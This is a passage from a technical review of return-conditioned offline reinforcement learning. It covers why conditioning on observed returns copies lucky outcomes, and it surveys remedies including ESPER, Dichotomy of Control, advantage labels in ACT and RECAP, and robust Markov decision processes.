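*You Can't Count on Luck* turns this diagnosis into a theorem. Let $\tau$ be an episode and $I(\tau)$ any summary of it, such as its return or final state. A goal $z$ is a value of that summary. The goal is consistently achievable if a policy conditioned on $z$ reaches it every time. For any goal that occurs in the data, and a model that fits the data exactly, this is true if and only if

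$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1},\, I(\tau) = z)$$

at every step. In words, someone who knows everything that has happened so far must not be able to predict the next state any better by also learning that the episode will reach the goal.

The proof treats the probability of an episode as a product of the agent's choices and the environment's responses.

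1. Training makes the new policy's choices as likely as they were in the recorded episodes that reached the goal.
2. If the environment's responses were also no different in those episodes from usual, the new policy will produce the same mix of episodes. All of them reached the goal, so the new policy always reaches it.
3. Conversely, if the new policy always reaches the goal, every response it can meet is one that leads there. The responses in the selected episodes then can't have been luckier than usual.

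The first version of the theorem used only the latest state and action. Other researchers found a counterexample, and the corrected version requires the whole history in both the condition and the policy's input.

In the gambling game, a target return of 1 fails the test because the second gamble wins half the time overall but won every time in the rounds that returned 1. A policy can get a return of 1 with certainty, but conditioning on that return doesn't reliably produce it. The theorem also suggests conditioning on something that chance does not affect, which is the repair used by a method called ESPER.

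The theorem identifies the targets that a policy will consistently achieve, which are not always the targets that make it perform well. When wind sometimes closes the bridge and traffic sometimes blocks the road, no policy can deliver every parcel on time. On-time delivery therefore fails the theorem's test, yet conditioning on it raised the robot's success rate from 50 to 56 percent. In the original calm-weather example, a target of 4 passes the test, although it makes the robot take the slower route.

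### How much randomness is too much

Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a limit on the size of the miss. They consider episodes of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $f(s_1)$ is the target in the starting state $s_1$, and the expectation averages over starting states. As usual, the target falls by each reward received.
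- $\pi_f$ is the policy conditioned on that target, and $J(\pi_f)$ is its true expected return. The left side is therefore the average shortfall.
- $\epsilon$ limits the randomness. Each action in each state has a usual reward and a usual next state, and the chance of anything else happening is at most $\epsilon$.
- $\alpha_f$ measures coverage. From every starting state, at least this fraction of the recorded episodes must have a return equal to the target.

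The $1/\alpha_f$ term comes from a rough calculation. Over $H$ steps, the chance of any surprise is at most $\epsilon H$. If only a fraction $\alpha_f$ of episodes hit the target, up to a fraction $\epsilon H/\alpha_f$ of those episodes could be due to surprises, and a policy that relies on a surprise that doesn't happen can lose up to $H$ points. The rarer the target, the larger the share of successful episodes that could be due to luck. This is a problem for anyone who wants better results than usual, because such results are rare.

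Surprises must be very rare for the bound to be useful. With ten steps and a target that one episode in ten reaches, a surprise rate of 1 percent gives a bound of 0.01 × (10 + 2) × 100 = 12, which guarantees nothing because the largest possible return is 10. A surprise rate of 0.1 percent lowers the bound to 1.2 points. For the best choice of target, a nearly identical bound, with 3 in place of 2, limits the gap between the conditioned policy and the best possible one.

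Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give one-step examples in which the loss matches the bound up to a constant factor. In one, the first action always gives a reward of $1-\epsilon$, while the second gives 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. A target of 1 makes the policy always choose the second action, which is far worse on average when $\epsilon$ is small. Lowering the target to $1-\epsilon$ makes it always choose the first.

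No target solves the next example. Both actions pay either 0 or 1. The good action pays 1 with probability $1-\epsilon$, but the old policy takes it with probability only $\epsilon$. The bad action pays 1 with probability $\epsilon$, and the old policy takes it the rest of the time. With a target of 1,

$$P(\text{good} \mid 1) = \frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon(1-\epsilon) + (1-\epsilon)\epsilon} = \frac12$$

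The only other return in the data is 0, and when $\epsilon$ is small, a target of 0 makes the good action even rarer than it was under the old policy.

When $\epsilon = 0.1$, the old policy succeeds 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 percent of the time. Conditioning on a return of 1 raises this to 50 percent, while always taking the good action would give 90 percent. The good action succeeds nine times as often as the bad one, but the old policy took it a ninth as often. These factors cancel in Bayes' rule, so the conditioned policy takes each action half the time.

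Supporters and critics can both cite this case. Because the returns are only 0 and 1, the target is an ordinary success label, and Russo's guarantee applies in full. Conditioning raises the success rate by a relative 178 percent, which equals the chi-squared divergence from the old policy, as the theorem requires. As with the two-armed bandit, though, one round of conditioning is a poor way to find the best policy. The success rate is still 40 percentage points below the best policy's, and neither a different target nor more data from the old policy would close that gap.

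### When the luck comes from the old policy

Conditioning can fail even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe one in which the first choice leads to one of two places. In the better place, one action earns 1 point per step, but the old policy chooses it only 10 percent of the time. In the worse place, the corresponding action earns half a point per step, and the old policy chooses it 50 percent of the time. In either place, the other action ends the earnings.

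Here the luck comes from the old policy's own later choices. To collect 5 points in the better place, the old policy must choose the right action five times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000. In the worse place it must do so ten times in a row, but the probability is higher, about 1 in 1,000. Conditioning on a return of 5 therefore favors the worse place by almost 100 to 1.

A target above $H/2$ would fix this, because half a point per step can't add up to that much. But such returns have a probability of at most $10^{-H/2}$ in the data, so the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with their length. For episodes of 20 steps, the probability is at most one in ten billion. Dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation behind value functions, avoids this problem because it only needs records of each action in each of the four states. It can use these to calculate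 what would happen if the agent kept choosing the 1-point action.

Conditioning can't generally combine the good parts of different episodes, an ability researchers call stitching. Suppose some episodes start at A, reach a junction and always turn the wrong way, while others start at B, reach the same junction and turn the right way. A value function learns from the second group that the junction is worth reaching, and this learned value can guide an agent that starts at A. A return-conditioned model's training data contains no example of a good return from A, even if the data is infinite.

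Brandfonbrener and colleagues confirmed this with neural networks in a simulation of a point moving on a plane, trained on records of a random walk. The reward was +1 for each step in the goal region and -1 for each step in a larger ring around it. Almost every walk that reached the goal had lost more in the ring than it gained, so high returns were extremely rare, and none of the return-conditioned models learned to get a positive return. The models did well when the reward rose smoothly toward the goal, though not as well as Implicit Q-Learning, a value-based method.

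Value-based methods performed best on most of the standard benchmark datasets that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried, by the widest margin in mazes that required stitching. Decision Transformer did best on a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations, which were good but not optimal, and too few for some value-based methods to remain stable. Those methods recovered with 5,000 episodes. Conditioning needs examples of good returns, while value-based methods need broad coverage of states and actions, and real datasets often have only one of these.

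### Choosing what counts as success

Many practitioners avoid exact returns and count every episode above a threshold as a success. Russo treats this as a proxy label and compares it with the faithful label, the random one whose chance of success equals the rescaled return. Let $A$ be an action's advantage in true return and $I$ the action-influence under the faithful label, and let tildes mark the same quantities under the proxy. Then in any state,

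$$\frac{\text{true gain with the proxy}}{\text{true gain with the faithful label}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I(s)}{I(s)}} \times \mathrm{Corr}\big(A, \tilde A\big)$$

where the gain is the improvement in expected return from one choice by the new policy. The square root compares how sharply the two labels distinguish between actions. The correlation, taken over the old policy's choices, measures whether the proxy favors the right ones. A proxy can therefore beat the faithful label if it is much sharper and still well aligned. If the correlation is negative, extra sharpness does extra harm.

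Applying the formula to the gambling game gives the following results. The old player averaged −2.17.

| What counts as success | Sharpness relative to the faithful label | Correlation with true advantage | Expected return after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | 1 | 1 | −1.69 |
| Return of at least 1 | 1.84 | 0.91 | −1.38 |
| Return of exactly 1 | 4.26 | 0.995 | −0.17 |
| Return above 1 | 7.38 | −0.81 | −5 |

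The faithful label gives a safe but small improvement over the old player. The target of 1, which looked poor compared with the sure option, gives more than four times that improvement. A threshold just above 1 more than doubles the old player's losses. Levine's exponential label is also a proxy. Conditioning on it raises the average of the exponential of the return, and a single win of 5 dominates that average.

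Russo's example has 100 arms with rewards between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5, with most rewards near 0 or 1. The remaining arm averages 0.9, and its rewards rarely stray far from that. The old policy picks all arms equally often. As the threshold rises, conditioning at first improves true performance well beyond what the faithful label achieves. Past a certain point, the improvement shrinks, and eventually conditioning performs worse than the old policy.

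The numbers are easy to reproduce if the good arm's rewards follow a Beta(18, 2) distribution and every volatile arm's follow Beta(0.5, 0.5), which is in the middle of Russo's range. With a threshold of 0.8, the good arm passes 92 percent of the time and a volatile arm 30 percent, so conditioning triples the good arm's probability, from 1 to 3 percent. The faithful label would raise it only to 1.8 percent. With a threshold of 0.99, the good arm passes 1.5 percent of the time and a volatile arm 6.4 percent. The good arm's probability then falls to about a quarter of 1 percent, because its consistently good rewards reach the threshold less often than the volatile arms' widely varying ones.

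Even the better threshold raises the average reward only from 0.504 to about 0.512, though 0.9 is achievable. Wanting a larger gain is a reason to keep raising the threshold, but the successful episodes don't show when this starts to do harm. Russo's test for weak results doesn't help, because the size of the policy change measures only improvement in the proxy. In the gambling game, the threshold above 1 changes the policy more than any other label in the table and gives the worst result. Finding the right threshold requires knowing how the new policy's true average return changes, which means either running the policy or estimating values.

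### Comparisons in random environments

*You Can't Count on Luck* also measures this effect in two games larger than toy problems. One is a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the agent earns 1 for building a tile worth 128 and 0 otherwise. Decision Transformer succeeded 57 percent of the time and Conservative Q-Learning 70 percent. Training on all 5 million steps of the dataset instead of 5 percent of them made no difference to return conditioning. However, since the only returns are 0 and 1, a target of 1 is again an ordinary success label. The result is therefore evidence that conditioning falls short of the best available policy, but not that it does worse than the policy that generated the data.

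In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20 percent chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the recorded games came from a strong player and half from one who played only in that column. The second player's wins came from luck, but they had the same label as the strong player's wins. On a scale from −1 to 1, Decision Transformer's score is at most 0.2 (a 60 percent win rate) in the paper's text but 0.8 in its results table. A simpler network trained in the same way scored 0.24, close to the figure in the text. Conservative Q-Learning scored 0.61.

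A recent test in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* favors conditioning. A retailer has 30 perishable items to sell over 20 periods and must set a price in each period while demand varies at random. Seven methods learned from 500 recorded episodes. RvS, a simple return-conditioned network, earned 97.0 percent of the best possible policy's average return, and Decision Transformer earned 96.3 percent. Conservative Q-Learning earned 92.6 percent, and two other cautious value-based methods earned about 92 percent. A value-based method with no protection against overestimating untried actions earned 24.7 percent.

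But plain imitation, which doesn't use returns, reached 96.8 percent. The recorded prices were already close to the best ones, so conditioning could do little to help or hurt, and the difference between RvS and imitation is within the margin of error. When 90 percent of the recorded behavior was random, both return-conditioned methods fell to 86 percent, while Conservative Q-Learning stayed near 92 percent. Imitation stayed above 95 percent because the most common price in each situation was still a good one. The survey attributes the drop in the conditioned methods to having less data near the target. The drop is also consistent with the argument about luck, since a high return depends more on strong demand when prices are random. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

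Value estimates can also cause problems in random environments. *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026) tested a hybrid called Q-learning Decision Transformer, which replaces some of the observed returns with estimates from Conservative Q-Learning, in a simulated mobile network. The hybrid beat the other methods when users' movements were only slightly random, but fell behind when they were highly random. The estimates ranked actions correctly, but their absolute values, which a return-conditioned model depends on, were often unrealistic.

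## The case for conditioning only on what the agent controls

A return-conditioned policy copies lucky choices because its label mixes what the agent did with what the environment did. Several research groups have kept the training method but changed the label to reflect only the agent's part. The simplest repair changes the rule for counting an episode as a success, while the most elaborate trains a full value function. They can be compared directly on the gambling game, where the old player averages −2.17, the best option always returns 1, and a plain return-conditioned policy scores at most −0.17 whatever target return it is given.

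### Labels that are right on average

Russo's faithful label is the simplest. It makes an episode's chance of counting as a success equal to its rescaled return. Returns in the gambling game run from −15 to 5, so rescaling means adding 15 and dividing by 20. A return of 5 then always counts as a success, a return of 1 counts 80 percent of the time, and a return of −15 never counts.

| Option | Average return | Share of rounds labeled a success | Old probability | New probability |
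|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | −5 | 50% | 33% | 26% |
| Second gamble | −2.5 | 62.5% | 33% | 32% |
| Sure option | 1 | 80% | 33% | 42% |

The new policy averages −1.69. The gain of 0.47 is only 15 percent of what the player would gain by always taking the sure option.

In general, the gain equals the variance of the options' average returns divided by the distance between the old player's average and the bottom of the scale, which is the worst return the scale allows for. If the scale had to allow for a loss of 100, the gain would fall from 0.47 to 0.06. The top of the scale has no effect. A rare disaster therefore reduces how much the method improves on the old player in every choice, including choices unrelated to the disaster.

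This fix doesn't require a second model. A developer can skip the random draw and instead weight each episode's training loss by its rescaled return, which has the same effect on average.

### Sorting episodes by behavior

*You Can't Count on Luck* proposes a stronger fix called ESPER, short for "environment-stochasticity-independent representations". It builds on the theorem that conditioning on a goal reliably achieves it only if knowing the goal doesn't help predict what the environment will do next. Training has three phases.

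1. Sort the recorded episodes into clusters that differ in what the agent did but not in how lucky it was.
2. Compute the average return of each cluster.
3. Train an ordinary return-conditioned policy, using the cluster's average in place of each episode's own return.

The first phase sets two models against each other. A clustering model reads a whole episode and assigns it to a cluster $I$. A transition predictor then tries to predict each next state from the cluster and the history $h_t$, which includes everything up to and including the current action. Their losses are

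$$L_{\text{cluster}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\beta_{\text{act}} \log p(a_t \mid s_t, I) + \beta_{\text{adv}} \log q(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, I)\big]$$

$$L_{\text{predict}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(s_{t+1} \mid h_t, I)\big]$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of the agent's action, $q$ is the transition predictor's probability for the next state, and the two constants $\beta$ set the weight of each term. The predictor gets better by lowering the second loss. The adversarial term, which contains $q$, pushes the clustering model to make those predictions worse. If a cluster held only winning bets, the predictor would know in advance that the bet was going to win, and the clustering model would pay for it.

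Putting every episode in one cluster would also satisfy the adversarial term, but the first term prevents this by requiring the cluster to help predict the agent's actions. In the second phase, a return predictor converges on each cluster's average return by minimizing its squared error on the recorded returns. At every step, ESPER can repeat this for the part of the episode that remains, so that the policy gets an up-to-date label.

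In the gambling game, the ideal clusters are the three options. Every round of the first gamble gets the label −5, including the rounds that paid 5. Only rounds of the sure option get the label 1, so a policy with a target of 1 always takes it.

The following table compares the best average result of each method, where 1 is the highest possible in every game.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
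|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 (at most 0.2 in the paper's text) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER's results also matched its targets more closely. Depending on the target, it won from 30 to 80 percent of its games of 2048, and in Connect Four the target almost completely determined whether it won or lost. This close match is useful when it isn't safe to test several targets before deploying a policy. A further test on the gambling game supports the theorem. Among versions of ESPER trained with different settings, those whose clusters helped the transition predictor performed worse.

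It is less clear how much ESPER improves on the behavior in its data. The data for the game 2048 came from a random player and an expert trained with PPO, a reward maximizer, and the average returns that ESPER assigned to its clusters matched the skill levels of those two players. Much of its success may therefore come from recognizing the expert's games and imitating all of them, including the ones the expert lost. Return conditioning can't do this, because it treats a random player's lucky win the same as an expert's win.

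The method has practical weaknesses too. It needs an environment that a model can learn to predict reasonably well, since a poor predictor can't detect that a cluster reveals the outcome. Adversarial training is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and different runs can produce different clusters. A cluster's average is also reliable only if the environment keeps behaving as it did in the records, which is doubtful when an opponent can improve.

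### Hiding luck from the policy's instructions

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) begins with a choice between a guaranteed reward of 10 and a gamble with a 1% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing. The gamble averages only 1, but a policy with a target of 100 always takes it. The method's name refers to the Stoic distinction between what people can and can't change.

Instead of a return, the policy receives a learned code $z$ (a latent variable) that summarizes how the rest of the episode went. Training minimizes the usual imitation loss under two constraints:

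$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t;\, z \mid h_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1};\, z \mid h_t) = 0$$

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one quantity helps to predict another. Here it must be zero, so once the history and current action are known, the code gives no further information about the next reward or state. The code may reveal that the agent will take the gamble, but not that the gamble will succeed.

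Earlier methods also used codes, but they limited the total information in the code with a KL penalty. This penalty applies equally to information about the agent's choices and information about the environment's randomness. A strong penalty leaves too little information about actions for different codes to produce different behavior, while a weak one lets the code include information about the randomness.

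A network can't enforce the two constraints exactly, so Yang and colleagues replace them with a penalty. They train an additional network $f$ to give high scores to the reward and next state that really followed, and low scores to random substitutes $\tilde r$ and $\tilde s$ drawn from the data. The penalty is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(r_t, s_{t+1}, z, h_t) - \log \mathbb{E}_{\tilde r, \tilde s}\big[\exp f(\tilde r, \tilde s, z, h_t)\big]\big]$$

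The more the code helps $f$ to pick out the true outcome, the larger the penalty, so training removes that information from the code.

A code has no obvious meaning, so nobody can directly choose a good one. Before the agent acts, the method samples many codes that are plausible in the starting state, estimates the average return $V(z)$ for each, and gives the policy the code with the highest estimate. In the opening example, the code for the gamble has a value of 1 and the code for the sure option has a value of 10.

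Yang and colleagues prove that this value is accurate if the constraints hold, the data reflect the real environment, and the models fit the data exactly. The proof is similar to the one for ESPER. Episodes with the same code are no luckier than usual, so a policy that makes the same choices earns the same average return.

When value estimates are imperfect, choosing the code with the highest estimate tends to select one whose value is overestimated. Reward maximizers have the same weakness. Here, though, the agent can choose only codes that describe behavior in the data, so an overestimate leads to a mediocre recorded behavior rather than an untried one.

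The first test used Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example in which conditioning on a win makes the good and bad actions equally likely. After training on 1,000 recorded choices, Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average in every variant tested.

The second test was FrozenLake, a small grid of ice on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. The data were 100 episodes from a trained agent, with random actions mixed in. When 30 percent of the actions were random, Dichotomy of Control and Decision Transformer performed about equally well. At 50 percent, Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness. At 70 percent, Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain imitation, while Dichotomy of Control still performed reasonably well. Dichotomy of Control also beat Decision Transformer on simulated robots with noise added to their movements, most clearly on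 the harder ones, such as a humanoid. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve stitching.

### Disagreements about ESPER

Yang and colleagues make three criticisms of ESPER. The first is that it ignores randomness in rewards, because its adversarial term only covers predictions of the next state. If a slot machine pays out a random amount and then looks exactly as it did before, that term does not stop the clusters from separating winning pulls from losing ones.

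They also object that ESPER still conditions on a number, so when two clusters with very different behavior have the same average return, the policy blends them. However, the proof above suggests that with an exact fit the blend would earn the same average return as either cluster, since merging two luck-free clusters adds no luck. The damage would come from inexact models. For instance, if half the drivers in the records steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a network that predicts a single average action will drive into it.

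The last criticism is the counterexample that led to a correction of ESPER's theorem. Suppose an agent makes two yes-or-no choices in a row, chance plays no part, and the second choice looks the same whatever the first one was. One cluster contains the episodes yes–yes and no–no, and the other contains yes–no and no–yes. Within each cluster, both answers are equally common at each step, so a policy that is given only the cluster and the current state will produce an episode from the wrong cluster half the time. A policy that is also given its first choice avoids this. Yang and colleagues' guarantee covers only the average return, but they prove that it holds even for a policy without memory, provided that the environment's responses depend only on the current state and action.

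### Judging one action at a time

ESPER and Dichotomy of Control summarize a whole course of behavior. *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues), a version of Decision Transformer, instead labels each action with its advantage. It first learns value functions for states, $V(s)$, and actions, $Q(s,a)$, then uses the difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ as the label. Because $Q$ averages over everything random that follows the action, a lucky win doesn't raise the label.

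In the gambling game, the first gamble has an advantage of −2.83, the second −0.33 and the sure option +3.17. A policy conditioned on a positive advantage always takes the sure option and earns 1.

This works only if the advantage is an average. Gao and colleagues also use a common alternative that combines an episode's actual rewards with estimated values, because $Q$ is hard to learn and often fails when rewards are rare. A setting called $\lambda$ determines how far ahead the method relies on actual rewards. At $\lambda = 1$, the label is the observed return minus $V(s)$, which they point out amounts to return conditioning. In the gambling game, half the rounds of each gamble and every round of the sure option would then get a positive label. The policy would take the sure option only half the time and average −1.38.

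When the agent acts, it also needs a target advantage, so Gao and colleagues train another network to predict the highest advantage in the data for each state. They report that ACT beat earlier sequence models on a range of tests, including some with random dynamics.

### Advantage labels on real robots

The largest test of this idea is π\*0.6, the robot model that Physical Intelligence described in November 2025. Physical Intelligence trained it with a method called RECAP.

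1. The robot attempts a task. People record whether it succeeded, and sometimes take over the controls to correct a mistake.
2. A value function learns from all the attempts so far. Each step costs 1 point and failure costs a large penalty, so the value of a situation indicates how soon the robot is likely to succeed from there.
3. The value function assigns every recorded action an advantage.
4. Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold for the task get the label "positive", as do all human corrections. The rest get the label "negative".
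5. The policy learns to imitate all the actions, good and bad, with the label as part of its text input. In use, the label is always positive.

The advantage in step 3 is an estimate over $N$ steps:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

The label is based on the sum of the actual rewards over $N$ steps and the value function's estimate of the rewards after that, so it excludes luck after those steps but not during them. If a shirt happens to fall open neatly, the movement before it may get a positive label it doesn't deserve.

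Amin and colleagues report success rates above 90 percent on every task except folding a varied pile of laundry. On that task and on making espresso, practice on the robot roughly halved the failure rate. In one experiment, the robot practiced folding T-shirts and shorts without human corrections. After two rounds of 300 attempts each, it completed 50 percent more items per hour. Another experiment tried to stop the robot from folding T-shirts with the collar facing down, as it often did. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly, with the collar facing up, 97 percent of the time.

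These results show that the method works in a messy physical setting, but they don't isolate the effect of luck. None of the models in the comparison was conditioned on raw returns, so the share of the improvement due to averaging is unknown.

Amin and colleagues compared ways of turning the value function into a policy. Using the same robot data, they trained one model with PPO and another with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions but gives exponentially more weight to those with a high advantage. Neither improved much on the starting model, while RECAP completed far more items per hour. This is good evidence that conditioning makes better use of a fixed, mixed collection of attempts. It is weaker evidence about reward maximization in general, because PPO is designed to learn from fresh attempts by the current policy, and here it needed very tight limits on each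 update to remain stable.

Two methods from 2026 also give robots a label to condition on. One of them, *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), uses a progress score between 0 and 1. Every step of a successful attempt or a correction gets 1, the steps leading into a mistake that is later corrected get 0, and the early steps of a failed attempt get partial credit that fades over time. After training, the robot always gets the label 1. In tests where experimenters deliberately disrupted the robot's work, the method raised the average success rate from 20 to 75 percent. Liufu and colleagues cite RECAP as related work but claim no advantage over methods they haven't tested directly. Their labels are meant to teach recovery from mistakes and don't remove luck, since an attempt that succeeded by luck gets 1 at every step.

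*ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) conditions on a type of behavior, as ESPER and Dichotomy of Control do. It sorts videos of human demonstrations into clusters and uses reinforcement learning to train a selector that chooses a cluster for each new scene. In 20 attempts at each of four real tasks, the robot had five more successes out of 80 (6.25 percentage points) than with Evo-RL, an earlier method that alternates between collecting attempts and retraining. The clusters mainly make the robot try a wider variety of movements, and no step in the sorting removes the influence of luck.

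### Correcting the target with a value function

Another group of methods keeps the return as the label or target but corrects it with other information from the data. Most were designed to solve stitching and don't necessarily solve the problem of luck. For example, Gao and colleagues describe Q-learning Decision Transformer, the hybrid that did poorly in highly random mobile networks, as labeling each step with the larger of the observed return and a cautious value estimate. This raises the labels of episodes that ended badly but leaves the labels of lucky ones unchanged. At the windy depot, a calm bridge trip would keep its label of 7, and a robot given a target of 7 would still take the bridge every time.

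In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) change the target while the agent acts. At every step, their method looks up the best return-to-go recorded from the current state and uses it as the new target. In the stitching example, an agent that starts at A would switch to a better target when it reaches the junction. An extended version considers several steps together and can find the best policy that the data support, without using dynamic programming.

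Liu and colleagues first analyze their method in deterministic environments, where the agent can always get the best recorded return again. In the gambling game, the best recorded return is 5, so a rule that picks the best return would make the policy take the worst gamble every time. The value functions in ACT and RECAP average over outcomes instead.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, address a different fault. They found that many return-conditioned models barely respond to the target. Their method, Q-Align DT, trains a value function $Q$ alongside the policy. During training, it raises or lowers the target by a random amount and penalizes the policy if a higher target leads to an action with a lower $Q$, or a lower target to one with a higher $Q$. The presence of a penalty depends only on the order of the values, so overestimating every action does no harm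 in this respect.

On nine standard datasets of simulated walking and running, Q-Align DT averaged 95 points, compared with 76 for Decision Transformer. Its score typically differed from the target by 9 points, versus 21 for Decision Transformer. Two earlier methods that train the policy directly to raise $Q$ scored around 90 but missed their targets by more than 30 points, because their training favored high returns whatever the target was. Yang and Zhang's main experiments didn't add randomness to these simulations. Since $Q$ is an expected return, ranking actions by it should in principle reduce the influence of luck, but the policy still learns to imitate actions labeled with observed returns.

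### Whether the value function has come back

Critics can object that these repairs give up the original idea. Decision Transformer was attractive because it needed no value function, but nearly all the methods that deal with luck estimate expected returns in some form.

| Method | What it estimates | How it learns the estimate | What it uses the estimate for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful labels | Nothing | – | – |
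| ESPER | Average return of a cluster | From recorded returns | Relabeling episodes |
| Dichotomy of Control | Average return for a code | From recorded returns | Choosing the code |
| RECAP | Value of a situation | From recorded returns | Labeling actions |
| ACT | Values of states and actions | Partly from its own estimates | Labeling actions |
| Q-Align DT | Values of actions | Partly from its own estimates | Training the policy |

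The objection is largely correct. Whether an action is good in a random environment depends on its average result, so any method that chooses well has to average somewhere. Faithful labels seem to avoid this only because the averaging happens during the policy's training, where each option's wins and losses count in proportion to how often they occur.

But the early supporters of conditioning complained that reward maximizers were unstable and hard to tune, not that they used averages. Two common features of value-based methods contribute to these problems. One is bootstrapping, in which a model learns its estimates from its other estimates, so errors can compound. The other is searching for the action with the highest estimate, which may be an action that the data don't cover and whose estimate is wrong.

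ESPER, Dichotomy of Control and RECAP avoid bootstrapping because their estimates come from ordinary supervised learning on recorded returns. The drawback is that RECAP's value function describes how well the robot and its human helpers have performed so far, not how well the best policy could do. Amin and colleagues recognize that a more standard estimator could be better in theory, but found theirs simple and highly reliable. ACT does bootstrap, though only from actions that appear in the data. Bootstrapping lets it estimate what would happen if the agent combined good parts of different episodes, which the simpler methods can't do.

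### How far the policy can leave its data

Conditioning differs most clearly from reward maximization in that it does not search for the action with the highest estimated value. In RECAP, the value function only labels each recorded action positive or negative, and the policy learns by imitation. If the policy fits the labeled data exactly, this limits how much more likely any action can become, as in success conditioning. If 30 percent of the recorded actions in some situation have a positive label, no action can become more than 3.3 times as likely, however badly the value function overestimates it. A reward maximizer with the same faulty value function could move all its probability to the overestimated action.

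This protection is limited because the cap applies to each choice separately, so the probability of a rare sequence of actions can grow by a much larger factor than that of any single action. The cap also depends on the threshold. If only 1 percent of actions count as positive, an action can become up to 100 times as likely. Amplifying the label's effect, as Frans and colleagues do, weakens the protection further. Amin and colleagues generally prefer to adjust the threshold, because strong amplification can push the robot toward extreme and aggressive movements.

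Imitation also makes training simpler. Many modern robot policies produce smooth movements by gradually refining random noise, which makes it hard to calculate the probability of a particular movement. Standard policy-gradient methods need that probability, but advantage conditioning doesn't because the label is just another input.

In Q-Align DT, the value function helps train the policy directly, which removes the cap. Yang and Zhang prove that if the data cover all actions, the policy approaches the action with the highest $Q$ as the target rises. They present this as an advantage, since an extreme target then leads to sensible behavior instead of erratic extrapolation. But it also makes the policy a reward maximizer at high targets, so it favors an action whose value is overestimated just as strongly as one whose value is accurate.

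## The case for conditioning on the worst case

Averaging removes luck from a label only if the odds stay the same, and an opponent can change them. Suppose a rival courier, rather than the wind, closes the bridge, and did so on one in ten recorded bridge trips. The average return for the bridge is then 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−10) = 5.3, which is higher than the road's 4. A method that labels each route with its average return, as ESPER does, will therefore send the robot over the bridge every time. Once the rival notices this, it can close the bridge every time, and every trip will return −10.

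Conditioning on observed returns is worse still, because it selects episodes in which the opponent made mistakes. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* proves that a conditioned policy is certain to reach its target if the opponent replies as it did in the recorded episodes that reached it. The proof assumes that these episodes involved no unusual luck apart from the opponent's replies. With a target of 7, this guarantee holds only against a rival who never blocks the bridge. Russo's theorem has a similar limit, since it guarantees a higher success rate only in the environment that produced the data, including the same rival.

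The alternative is to label each action with its worst-case return, the return it secures against the rival's most harmful reply. The bridge is then labeled −10 and the road 4, so a robot with a high target takes the road and earns 4 whatever the rival does.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Planning for the worst case is older than outcome conditioning and began as a way to handle errors in estimated transition probabilities. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, studied planners who estimate these probabilities from limited data. A policy that is best for the estimates can be poor for the true probabilities. Both papers therefore replace each estimate with an uncertainty set of all the probabilities plausible given the data, and define a policy's value as its expected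 return under the worst member of the set. Journal articles presenting both versions of this approach were published in 2005.

Suppose the wind closed the bridge on 10 percent of the recorded trips, but there are too few records to rule out a true rate of 20 percent. At 20 percent, the bridge returns 3.6 on average, while the road returns 4 in any weather. A robust planner therefore takes the road, while an ordinary planner uses the 10 percent estimate and takes the bridge.

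The planner finds the best policy by working backward from the end of the episode with the robust Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\big[r(s,a,s') + V(s')\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the uncertainty set for action $a$ in state $s$. The planner averages over the next state $s'$ under each candidate $p$, finds the lowest average for each action, and picks the action whose lowest average is highest. If the true probabilities lie in the sets, the resulting policy's expected return is at least $V$, and no other policy has a better guarantee. The planner can build the sets from data at a chosen confidence level, such as 95 percent. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that planning with such sets takes little more computation than ordinary planning.

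The equation depends on an assumption called rectangularity, which Iyengar explains by imagining an adversary who picks the probabilities. The adversary's choice for one state and action must not restrict its choices for any other. The assumption isn't always realistic. Iyengar gives the example of an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its exact color. The chance of red is one third whatever the mix.

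Suppose that between 10 and 50 of the balls are blue. A rectangular calculation may assume 10 blue balls at the first step, so that the chance of "not green" is 40/90, and 50 at the second, so that the chance of red given "not green" is 30/80. The product is one sixth, half the true chance of red. Rectangularity therefore exaggerates the danger when one fixed unknown affects several steps. It suits an opponent better, since an opponent can choose each reply separately.

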